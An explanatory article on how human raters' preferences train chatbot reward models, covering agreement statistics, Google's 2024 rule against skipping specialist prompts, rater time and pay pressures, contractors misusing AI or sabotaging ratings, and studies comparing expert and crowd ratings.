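# Rater expertise and the quality of human feedback for chatbots: what happens when raters skip or guess on specialist prompts

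## How do human ratings shape a chatbot?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The model learns to do this from an enormous amount of human writing, in a stage called pre-training. That writing includes bad advice and abuse as well as good sense, and a model that has only been pre-trained will reproduce both. Companies therefore pay people to rate the model's answers, and use the ratings to change how it answers. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

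Researchers and companies call these people annotators, labelers, evaluators or crowdworkers, and "rater" covers them all. Anyone can judge much of what they see, such as a birthday poem, a packing list or a polite email to a landlord. But users also ask chatbots about drug doses, tax law, mathematical proofs and broken code. These are specialist prompts, whose answers only someone trained in the field can check reliably. A rater with that training is a specialist for that prompt, and any other rater is a generalist, however well educated (a cardiologist is a generalist on tax law). A generalist who meets a specialist prompt can skip it, if the project's rules allow that, or give a rating that is partly a guess. How much harm the guess does depends on what happens to the rating after it is submitted.

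### One question, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. Apixaban thins the blood, which lowers the risk that a clot reaches the brain and causes a stroke. The user is having a tooth out on Thursday and asks the chatbot whether to stop the tablets first.

Suppose the company runs the model twice on this prompt and gets two different answers, because the model picks its words partly at random. Answer A tells the user to keep taking the tablets for a simple extraction, to warn the dentist, and to check with whoever prescribed them. Answer B tells the user to stop three days beforehand and to cover the gap with heparin injections. B is longer, has neat headings and gives exact days. A cardiologist would easily choose A, because one simple extraction rarely bleeds enough to justify the added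 risk of a stroke from stopping the tablets, and heparin cover is not routine with this drug. To a generalist, B may well look more thorough.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the process in four steps. Raters rank the answers. If several raters ranked the same answers, the company combines their rankings, for instance by majority. It uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can give any answer a score. Then it uses reinforcement learning to make the chatbot more likely to give answers with high scores.

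Developers use a reward model because it can score far more answers than people could read. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) points out that human labour is scarce compared with machine labour. But each rating then affects the scores of answers to many other prompts. A rater's choice between two answers about apixaban and a dental procedure, for example, also slightly shifts the scores of answers about other drugs and operations that no rater saw.

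The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a reward, written *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model, partway through training, gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since *e* to the power of −0.8 is about 0.45, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.45), or about 0.69. So the reward model predicts that about 69 raters in 100 would choose A.

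Training on a rating adjusts the rewards to make the rater's choice more probable, and the adjustment is stronger the further the prediction was from that choice. Since the predicted probability of A is 0.69, a vote for A widens the gap between the rewards with a strength of 0.31 (1 minus 0.69), while a vote for B narrows it with a strength of 0.69. At this point in training, a generalist's mistaken vote for B therefore changes the gap more than twice as strongly as a cardiologist's vote for A.

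Two properties of the formula matter for specialist prompts. First, it uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so a reward doesn't measure whether an answer is true. If both answers are false, the less bad one still gets the higher reward. Second, it takes only the rater's choice as input, so a guess counts as much as a considered judgment unless the project also records how sure the rater was and uses that record.

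In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training strengthens the patterns that scored well. If enough raters chose answers like B, those patterns will include the confident timetable. Some companies use a shorter method, Direct Preference Optimization, which drops the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the raters' comparisons. This method is simpler, but it offers no more protection against bad comparisons.

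### The forms a rating takes

The choice between A and B is a preference rating, which records which answer the rater judges better. Lodoen and Orchard list it with two other forms of feedback, a yes or no and a comment in the rater's own words. They also show ChatGPT asking an ordinary user to pick one of two responses, and they presume that OpenAI uses these choices in a later reward model.

Other projects ask raters for a numerical score, such as one to seven. Scores give more information than a choice between two answers, because a rater can mark both as poor. A company can still turn scores into comparisons by treating a 6 as beating a 4. For an accuracy rating, the rater judges whether an answer, or a single claim in it, is true. In 2022, Glaese and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose work Coyne discusses, tried something close to a checklist. They asked raters whether an answer broke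 particular rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice".

These forms of feedback require different amounts of knowledge from a generalist. Anyone can say which of two answers about apixaban reads better, but judging whether the three-day gap is right requires knowing the answer or looking it up. A written critique falls somewhere between the two, because a rater who must give reasons can still give reasons about tone.

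A current project combines several of these forms. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a September article on the news site 404 Media about leaked OpenAI documents, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. The dashboard hides the username but sometimes shows a summary of what the same user has asked before. Contractors must escalate tasks that raise safety concerns or contain personal information.

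IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which retells the 404 Media investigation, adds that the scale runs from one to seven and that the project's goal is for ChatGPT to flatter users less, use fewer emojis and sound more restrained. One contractor complained that the guidelines change often and have sometimes contradicted each other. This is only one worker's account, but it bears on quality because raters who follow different versions of a rule will disagree for reasons unrelated to the answers.

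Project Lily's contractors could easily summarize the apixaban question: the user wants to know whether to pause a blood thinner before dental work. Much of the critique is easy too, since any careful reader can tell whether an answer is clear or gushing. Accuracy is harder to judge, and the published accounts leave some doubt about how much of it the contractors must assess. The instruction guide that Cox quotes says that an excellent response should "provide helpful and accurate assistance". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says that the project does not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. The outlet infers that at least one other team probably does. Even if contractors only have to flag obvious mistakes, most people would miss the one in Answer B, which is obvious to a cardiologist.

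### Agreement and error

A company rarely knows the right rating in advance, so it often judges the quality of ratings by how often raters agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same rating. This measure can make raters look more reliable than they are, because even two people choosing ratings at random will agree some of the time.

Cohen's kappa removes that part. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides the result by the most that the raters could have gained over chance:

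$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be calculated when some ratings are missing, and on a numerical scale it can treat a 6 against a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7.

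The invented figures below show why the correction matters. Two raters both judge 100 items in each of two jobs, and their disagreements split evenly between the two directions.

| | Which answer is better, A or B? | Is this answer accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose the first option (A, or "accurate") | 50 | 82 |
| Both chose the second option (B, or "inaccurate") | 20 | 2 |
| They disagreed | 30 | 16 |
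| Percentage agreement | 70% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 54.5% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.34 | 0.12 |

Agreement was higher on the accuracy job, at 84%, but chance alone would produce 82%. Each rater said "accurate" 90 times in 100, so by chance both would say "accurate" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would say "inaccurate" 1% of the time. The raters beat chance by only two of a possible 18 points. They almost never picked out the same bad answer, and picking out bad answers was the purpose of the job.

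Raters can also agree and be wrong, a problem that correcting for chance agreement doesn't remove. Ratings that differ from what a careful, competent judge would give are called label noise. Some of this noise is random error, which has no consistent direction and lowers agreement, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. The rest is systematic error, which favors one kind of answer, as when raters who cannot check a medical claim keep choosing the answer with the exact timetable. Systematic error can raise agreement because raters make the same mistake.

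IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, citing 404 Media, reports that an anonymous contractor who had trained models for several firms admitted to either choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose. Random choices produce random error, while deliberately picking the worst answer produces systematic error.

Whether extra raters help depends on this distinction. Suppose three raters judge the apixaban answers independently and each has an 80% chance of being right. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time, so the extra two are worth paying for. If each has only a 40% chance, because B's polish misleads more people than it alerts, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than asking one rater. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that Coyne appeals to when discussing how to combine ratings.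 The theorem requires raters who are right more often than not and who err independently, and generalists judging a specialist prompt may meet neither condition.

### Who rates

The best-known early procedure for selecting raters comes from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how the researchers screened contractors before hiring them through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They measured how often each candidate agreed with them when labelling texts for sensitive content and when ranking model answers. They also scored candidates' written replies to sensitive prompts from one to seven, and asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two tests and six out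 of seven on the third, and made the final choice subjectively.

All of this tests whether a candidate's judgments match the researchers'. This is a sensible test if the task is to spot a slur or a clumsy summary. It guarantees very little on the apixaban question, because a candidate could match a machine-learning researcher on every item without either of them knowing how long the drug stays in the blood.

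Anthropic used a looser method in the same year. Bai and colleagues "did not filter workers based on agreement or other direct measures of label quality", in a passage that Coyne quotes. They chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, banned a small number whose work was very poor, and let the rest interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would give about as much value for money as a smaller, more strictly checked set. This method tested medical knowledge no more than OpenAI's did, so a worker who could hold a sophisticated conversation about stroke could still choose B.

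Lodoen and Orchard put agreement at 76% for OpenAI's raters and 63% for Anthropic's. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, kappa would be about 0.52 and 0.26, respectively. The percentages are second-hand and deserve some caution, because Lodoen and Orchard say OpenAI screened for agreement among the raters, whereas Ouyang and colleagues describe screening for agreement with the researchers.

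By 2026 the companies were recruiting by profession. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* lists doctors, litigators and air traffic controllers among the people they want. Mercor, a firm that recruits for AI developers, says its training jobs pay $105 an hour on average. One of its listings offers up to $350 an hour for expertise in psychiatry, to design clinical scenarios and judge a model's answers against evidence-based standards. Another offers $50 an hour for "generalists" with strong writing and reasoning and a "quality-obsessed mindset" to review AI search output for errors. Project Lily is at the lower end of this range, paying more than $50 an hour according to a contractor. IBTimes Australia reports that a firm called Crossing Hurdles does some of its recruiting and Mercor handles payment.

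These figures come from a company and a few job listings, so they show what firms offer, not what most raters earn. If a rating takes ten minutes, the psychiatrist's costs about $58 at the top rate and the generalist's about $8. A company with many thousands of prompts therefore has a strong reason to send specialists only the prompts that need them. In this process, which the industry calls routing, a person or program must first identify those prompts.

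Mercor told 404 Media that its experts "are hired for their expertise and judgement". That may well be true, but it doesn't establish whether specialist prompts reach the right experts. Some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to a document that IBTimes Australia cites, and a cardiologist among them improves the rating on a prompt about apixaban only if the prompt reaches that cardiologist.

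### Other graders, and ratings that only measure

Human ratings are now one of several signals used to train chatbots. A program can grade answers that have a checkable result, by comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. For other answers, a company can pay specialists to write a rubric, a list of criteria that someone else or another model uses to score each answer. A language model can also rank the answers itself. Coyne calls this a major new trend, much cheaper than human feedback, and cites early studies in which it did about as well or better on benchmarks. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, people write a set of principles and a model applies them.

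Companies still use human raters despite these developments. Project Lily was running in September 2026, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. The apixaban question shows part of the reason. No test suite exists for advice to an individual patient about a tooth, and someone who knows the field has to write the rubric.

Companies also collect some ratings only to evaluate a chatbot, not to train it. For example, a company may have raters compare last month's model with this month's to learn whether the new one is better. Mistakes in these ratings don't change the chatbot's parameters, but they mislead the people who read the results. Those people may then release a model that writes better but gives worse medical advice.

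### Facts, taste and authority

Expertise matters more for some ratings than for others. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles for raters that help show where it matters. Under the extension model, raters stand in for the company's designers and answer as the designers would if they had time. His main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". Under the evidence model, a rating gives the designers a reason to believe something they did not already know. Under the authority model, raters have a right to decide because they represent the public, as a jury or a small legislature does.

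Each role calls for different raters. For extension, raters must be able to predict the designers' judgments. For authority, they should be a random or representative sample of the public, and testing whether they agree would be inappropriate because raters drawn from a divided public should disagree. For evidence, the choice of raters depends on the kind of fact in question. A representative pool is enough to establish what the community thinks, but raters judging a fact about the world, such as the bleeding risk from an extraction, need what Coyne calls epistemic credentials. He allows that a project may exclude people who lack them.

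The apixaban answers raise all three. Whether B is too wordy depends on the style OpenAI wants. Whether a chatbot should advise on prescription drugs at all is arguably for the public to decide. Whether stopping for three days is safe is a medical question, and it is the only one of the three on which the cardiologist has a better claim to be heard than anyone else. The roles can also overlap. If the designers simply want the medicine to be right, a rater must know the medicine to extend their wishes faithfully, and there is little reason to use agreement with the researchers as an entry test.

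Coyne drew his categories from a close reading of published methods and did not test whether raters behave differently under each. He also points out that InstructGPT's raters were told to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not whose standard to apply. He suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why agreement in the field is so often low.

He proposes breaking a rating into separate dimensions and choosing the raters for each one. For the apixaban question, a generalist would score clarity and tone, and a cardiologist would judge only whether the advice is correct. This requires more ratings per answer and more work to organise them, but it uses the specialist's expensive time only where it is needed. With one overall preference between A and B, the reward model receives the same vote for B whether the rater checked the medicine or just liked the headings.

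## What are raters told to do with prompts they do not understand, and what do they do?

In December 2024, Google told the contractors who rate its chatbot, Gemini, to stop skipping specialist prompts and rate the parts they understood. This resembles the generalist's role in a project that splits a rating into parts, where a generalist can score the wording of an answer and leave the medical content to a cardiologist. It is unclear whether a specialist then rated the parts the Gemini contractors did not understand.

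### Google's rule of December 2024

The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned outsourcing company. TechCrunch, a technology news site, broke the story after seeing the internal guidance, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* and Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* both retell it. Under the old guidelines, contractors were supposed to skip prompts for which they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". For example, someone with no scientific background could skip a niche cardiology question. GlobalLogic then announced a change from Google, and the new guidelines said "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Contractors now had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked domain knowledge.

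Raters could still skip tasks in two cases, neither of which depended on their knowledge of the subject. They could skip a task that was missing information, such as the full prompt or response, or one with harmful content that they could evaluate only after signing a special consent form.

One contractor objected in internal correspondence, writing that they had thought "the point of skipping was to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". This assumes that skipped prompts went to someone better. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity, also describes the old rule as passing the task to someone with more knowledge. It doesn't explain who that person was or how the task reached them. If GlobalLogic dropped skipped prompts, the old rule prevented uninformed ratings without adding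 informed ones.

If the apixaban question reaches a generalist under the new rule, the generalist can fairly score the tone, the headings and whether the answer addresses the question. Answer B does well on all of these. The generalist then adds a note about having no medical knowledge. The effect depends on the rating form. If accuracy has its own box and the rater may leave it empty, Google gets a usable judgment of style and no false judgment of the medicine. If the form has only one overall score, the rater must score the whole answer after judging only part of it, and the note is the only warning. That does little damage if Google filters out the ratings with notes, or at least doesn't treat them as judgments of accuracy. If nobody reads the notes, the result is an ordinary forced rating, meaning one that a rater gives because the rules or the pay leave no practical way to skip. The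 published accounts don't describe the form or what Google does with the notes.

Google replied after Engadget first published its article. It said raters do many kinds of work across its products and judge style and format as well as content. It said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms", but in aggregate help Google measure how well its systems are working. A spokesperson also argued that the new wording would not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because Google was asking contractors to rate only the parts they understood.

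Part of Google's argument is clearly right. A rater who has never heard of apixaban can still spot a broken table, and if everyone skips medical prompts, nobody reports the broken tables in medical answers. Google could also have argued that skipping distorts measurement, because if raters skip the prompts they find hard, the average score reflects only Gemini's performance on the easier ones.

The claim about algorithms is harder to assess. Google repeated it in 2025, when a spokesperson told the Guardian, as quoted by Futurism, that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Even if Google uses the ratings only for evaluation, mistakes in them can still affect which version it releases, and an indirect effect like this is consistent with the statement. But some of GlobalLogic's work for Google went beyond evaluation. The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped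 train Google’s AI bot*, from June 2024, describes contractors who wrote and corrected Gemini's answers. Both accounts can be true, since Google's statement covers only ratings, and the company may treat a corrected answer differently from a score.

Google also pointed Engadget to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it released that week that tests whether a model's answer is accurate to the material it is given. The benchmark could detect when a chatbot misreports a drug leaflet the user has pasted in. The user in the apixaban example pasted nothing, so this kind of test would have no text to check the three-day gap against.

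The published reporting is not enough to tell whether Gemini's answers got worse. That would require knowing how many prompts contractors used to skip, who rated those prompts instead, and how the ratings changed after December 2024. Even a visible drop in quality would be hard to attribute to the rule, because Google was also changing Gemini in the same weeks and had just previewed version 2.0.

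It is also unclear whether the rule still applies, and the workforce has changed since then. More than 200 contractors on Google's AI projects lost their work in August 2025, according to Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*, which retells a WIRED report. Many reportedly had master's degrees or doctorates and belonged to a group called "super raters". If Google still sends some prompts to people with more training, fewer of those people may now work at GlobalLogic.

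### What other projects tell their raters

OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT addressed the problem indirectly. Raters preparing training data had to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness. OpenAI reversed this for the final evaluations, where raters were not to prefer a more helpful answer over a more truthful one in high-stakes areas such as medical and legal advice. Raters can follow this rule only if they can tell which answer is more truthful. OpenAI told raters to mark two answers as tied if the answers were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways and the rater could not tell which was more likely to harm someone.

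A tie is better than a vote for Answer B, but it records "I don't know" as a judgment that the two answers are equally good. A cardiologist who thinks two answers are equally safe and a generalist who doesn't know which is safer would submit the same rating.

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert based his *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) partly on OpenAI's guidelines. He asks raters to compare two responses on a slider from 1 to 8. The scale has no midpoint, so a rater who sees a tie must still lean slightly one way by choosing 4 or 5. But a rater who doesn't know the topic may do some light research or skip the task. Lambert's example is a conversation between Harry Potter and Hermione, which a rater could learn enough about in a few minutes of reading. Light research on the blood thinner apixaban might make a rater more confident without making the rating much better.

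*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of human comparisons of AI answers, has a longer list of rules. Raters rank two responses by strength of preference and justify the ranking in 10 to 50 words. They may check facts with a public search engine, but only in sources without a paywall, which excludes much medical and legal reference material. Raters flag prompts that contain personal information, may involve copyrighted material or need capabilities the models may not have, and nobody rates a flagged prompt. These reasons depend on the prompt rather than the rater's expertise, so a cardiologist and a generalist should flag the same prompts. The reasons for escalating a task in OpenAI's Project Lily, safety concerns and personal information, also depend on the prompt.

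A skip for lack of knowledge is different because it depends on the rater. The clearest example is *UltraMedical* (2024), a collection of biomedical training data. The researchers asked one person, whom they call a "human expert", to review 1,000 pairs of answers to questions from clinical practice, exams and open research. The reviewer had to choose the more honest, helpful and harmless answer, without favouring the longer one, and could consult an explanation by GPT-4. If the reviewer could not choose, either from lack of knowledge or because the question contained an error, they had to click skip and leave a comment with the question's number.

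So the researchers expected some medical questions to fall outside even their expert's knowledge, which is sensible, since a dermatologist may know little about blood thinners. The comment is useful because a skip without a reason doesn't show whether the question was flawed or just hard. Google's contractors also had to leave a note, but they had to submit a rating with it.

Another approach is to match people to prompts before the work starts. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that judge answers about images as well as text, needed correct judgments on college-level questions in 30 subjects. Its developers worked with Surge AI, a data company, to recruit experts in each subject and in mathematics, at $250 an hour. They say that finding people who could judge such answers accurately was a key challenge. Raters who see only questions from their own field have much less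 need to skip. But $250 is about 17 times the median hourly wage of $15 that AWU-CWA and TechEquity found among American data workers. A company might well pay that for a benchmark of limited size but not for every chat it wants rated.

Of these instructions, only Google's new rule expressly forbids raters from skipping a prompt for lack of knowledge. Other large AI companies may have similar rules that haven't become public. Google's rule was leaked, while most of the other examples come from researchers who published their guidelines with their data.

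### Tasks outside a rater's field

Generalists were rating specialist material for Google before it changed the rule. The Christian Science Monitor spoke to half a dozen people who had worked on Gemini through GlobalLogic, several of them humanities academics. One of them, Hayes Hightower Cooper, had been an English teaching assistant at Vanderbilt University. His prompts included a question about which cricketer was better and another about the weaknesses of different petri dishes for growing black mold. The qualities he rated included grammar, clarity and sensitivity, which an English graduate can judge without knowing any microbiology.

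Later accounts concern medicine. People who rate AI answers told the Guardian that they had to assess medical responses without being qualified to do so, according to SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*. Futurism, drawing on another Guardian report, describes a rater who was under pressure to work faster and whose tasks included text about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined someone sitting in a car after a diagnosis and googling the text she was editing. Nieman Lab describes a journalist who reviews anonymised chats from other companies' products, such as Meta AI and ChatGPT, for the platform Outlier, at $17 to $20 an hour on most projects. Many of the chats are about everyday tasks such as cover letters, but they often turn to maths or health.

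These are individual accounts, most of them second-hand and some anonymous. They show that raters without medical training have had to judge medical answers, but not what share of medical prompts went to such raters.

Between April and July 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. AWU-CWA also campaigns for these workers. Respondents included writers and internet safety evaluators, so not all of them rate chatbots.

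The report's summary states that 87% regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training. The detailed answers are less dramatic:

| How often respondents receive tasks without adequate training | Share |
|---|---|
| Very often (several times a day) | 20% |
| Often (several times a week) | 26% |
| Sometimes (at least once a month) | 37% |
| Never | 13% |

The first three rows add up to 83%. The 87% figure excludes only those who answered "never", so it probably includes a few people who chose a less frequent option. "Regularly" is also a generous word for once a month, though 46% face such tasks every week, which is still a lot. But "adequate training" here may mean instruction in the employer's own rules, which a cardiologist could also lack, so the survey doesn't measure how often generalists receive specialist prompts.

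Two of the interviews come closer to that question. A worker with a doctorate recalled that the company had sought experts in particular areas of biology but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. A former Outlier worker, an expert in business, described a non-expert marking down a response, which then had to be appealed. Managers, the worker added, preferred people to raise their average by doing more good work rather than by appealing. Even when a specialist gets the right prompt, someone who knows less may make the final judgment.

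### Time limits

A rater who doesn't know the answer can sometimes look it up, but only if the job allows enough time. Raters were complaining about speed before Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays a Bloomberg report on contractors who reviewed Bard's answers at a very fast pace for as little as $14 an hour.

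One contractor interviewed by The Christian Science Monitor put the pace at close to a thousand tasks a day, in testimony that seven others co-signed. Another, the anthropologist Mariangela Mihai, said that with a team of four she completed 12,000 tasks in four days. If four people shared those equally and worked eight-hour days, each task took about 38 seconds. Many of the tasks may have been very simple, but 38 seconds isn't enough to look up the rules on blood thinners and dental work, let alone check two answers against them.

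In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of this group felt the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. One contractor on Google projects had five minutes per task and spent all day checking facts. SlashGear's writer, who has done rating work, also found the time too short to do the work carefully.

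More than 60% of respondents sometimes skip or escalate a task because the time estimate is too short, and 33% do so frequently every week. So when a rater skips a medical prompt, the company can't tell whether the rater lacked the knowledge or just the time to review a long answer, unless it asks. This may be one reason for a company to distrust skipping, though Google did not give it when explaining its new rule.

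Pay can discourage both research and skipping. A worker for Telus, another of Google's contractors, said that anyone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task is paid for five. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, a five-minute task would pay $1.25. A rater who spent 15 minutes reading about apixaban would therefore earn $5 an hour, while one who guessed within five minutes would earn the full rate. A former Outlier worker said that tasks there expired after a maximum time and the worker then received nothing.

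A rater who skips a prompt may have to wait unpaid if no other task is ready. Two-thirds of respondents spend at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% get paid for that time. Raters can therefore be forced in practice to rate a prompt even where the written rules allow them to skip it.

### AI tools, random choices and sabotage

A rater under this kind of pressure may bluff, which means submitting a guess, a reaction to style or an AI tool's output as if it were an informed judgment. A contractor who followed Google's new rule honestly would not be bluffing, because they would note that they lacked the knowledge. But some raters hide how they reach their ratings.

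For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects, two of them through Mercor. Two of the three knew of people who had lost the work for using AI. One said it happens "all the time" and is the surest way to get thrown off a project. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, in which the employer complained about the "authenticity" of the work.

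On paper, the rules against using AI are strict. An internal document for the contractors who review others' work forbids them to use AI, including Grammarly and AI translation. It also bars them from using AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable, so they look for signs such as repetitive words, too many em dashes and very fast work. They must not tell the rater what made them suspicious. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it has confirmed using AI.

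Most of these signs appear in written comments. A rater who asked a chatbot which apixaban answer was better, clicked its choice and wrote a clumsy comment by hand would show few of them. Reviewers may therefore mostly catch raters who let a chatbot write their comments, even if those raters chose the rating themselves. Letting a chatbot choose the rating is worse for the company, which would then be recording a chatbot's preference as a human one.

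No one knows how common any of this is. One of Cox's sources claimed that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", but that is an impression, not a count. Dozens of dismissals would be a tiny fraction of the workforce on a project with more than 10,000 contractors, but dismissals don't include anyone the reviewers missed. The contractor with the termination letter didn't mention difficult prompts, but described needing "a little boost" and feeling no joy in the work. That suggests boredom more than ignorance, and a bored specialist could do the same.

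The contractor who admitted to making random and deliberately bad choices was a fourth source of Cox's, and told him that the bad choices were meant as sabotage. To pick the worse answer deliberately, a rater must be able to recognise it. On the apixaban question, a generalist who wanted to do harm might mistake the shorter, plainer Answer A for the worse one and vote for the safe advice. The contractor wondered whether any of it mattered when hundreds of other people were rating too. Other raters may outvote a saboteur if several of them rate the same two answers, but not if the project collects only one rating for each prompt.

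## How differently do specialists and generalists rate the same answers?

Even an honest non-specialist with enough time may score an answer differently from a specialist. Several research teams have measured this difference by giving both groups the same material. Their results range from close agreement to opposite verdicts, partly because they asked raters to judge very different things. The teams also used the word "expert" loosely, applying it to communications professors in one study, in-house staff trained in annotation in another, and mostly junior doctors in a third.

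### Pooled amateurs and professional translators

Developers of language software were comparing experts with cheaper raters long before ChatGPT. In *Cheap and Fast – But Is It Good?* (2008), Snow and colleagues compared labels from experts with labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for very small tasks. The five tasks included scoring the emotion in a headline and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On the headlines, it took an average of about four workers per item to match the quality of one expert, and four workers cost far less than an expert.

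The headline task suited crowd workers because any fluent reader can tell whether a headline is sad. Averaging the workers' ratings also helped, which suggests that much of their error was random.

For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues asked professional translators to evaluate leading machine translation systems from a 2020 competition that crowd workers had already ranked. The professionals ranked the systems substantially differently and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. They also marked individual errors, whereas the crowd had given overall scores, so the change of method may explain part of the difference. But the best systems by then wrote fluently, so raters could no longer rely on clumsy wording to find mistakes, a difficulty that chatbots also pose.

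### Empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found a wide gap between specialists and generalists on a subject that most people feel qualified to judge. They took 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to be supportive. People wrote all the supportive replies, but rating them resembles rating a chatbot's reply to an upset user. Raters scored each conversation under one of four schemes. The schemes had 21 questions in total, such as whether the reply validated the person's emotions or gave unsolicited advice.

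The experts were three of the paper's authors: two senior communications professors and a junior scholar whom one of them had trained. The crowd workers came from Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Prolific, and between one and eleven of them rated each conversation. Both groups answered the same questions on the same scales.

Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for numerical scales. It squares the distance between two ratings, so a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The experts' median kappa with one another was 0.58. Between the crowd and the experts it was 0.33. (The paper's discussion section puts this second figure at 0.20, but the values for the 21 separate questions have a median of 0.33.)

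Crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. By the experts' standard this is systematic error, so hiring more crowd workers would not average it away. Where several workers had rated the same conversation, their average usually still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another. Training did not close the gap either. One group of Upwork workers, who had received up to an hour of training with feedback, reached a kappa of 0.51 with the experts when judging whether a reply explored the other person's experiences. The experts reached 0.74 to 0.84 among themselves.

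One reply began "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One of four crowd workers agreed, but the other three thought the reply validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way.

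On four of the 21 questions, the crowd matched the experts' median rating at least as closely as a typical pair of experts matched each other. These included whether the reply was easy to understand, whether it was on topic, and whether it expressed warmth.

For one set of conversations, the people who had asked for support also answered six questions about how the replies made them feel. The crowd's ratings agreed with theirs better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. A company that wants to know whether users will feel comforted might therefore learn more from the crowd than from the experts. Kumar and colleagues are wary of this reading. They suggest that the crowd and the people seeking support may both have inflated their ratings because generous ratings seem more socially acceptable, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Even if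 the crowd is better at judging comfort, that argument doesn't apply to the question about apixaban and the tooth, because a user who feels reassured by Answer B still faces a higher risk of a stroke.

### Hate speech

A German study found a much narrower gap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected comments from political parties' TikTok accounts. Six crowd workers, all proficient in German, labelled whether the comments were hostile to immigrants. One independent person, whom the paper calls a domain expert, then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels.

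The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 106 of the 120 comments (88.3%), for a kappa of 0.73. Agreement was 96.3% on comments where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% where it was split, so disagreement within the crowd was a fairly good sign that the expert might differ. The crowd's majority called 38 comments hostile and the expert called 36, so the crowd didn't lean toward either label.

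These figures describe a majority vote, which many rating projects don't collect. The expert's agreement with individual crowd workers averaged a kappa of 0.65, which is still respectable and higher than the workers' average of 0.47 with one another. But the test was small, with only one expert and 120 comments, and a second expert might have judged some comments differently.

### Why one gap is wide and the other narrow

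The kappas of 0.33 and 0.73 aren't exactly comparable, because the two studies used different scales and only one weighted disagreements. But the difference is large, and much of it comes from differences between the tasks.

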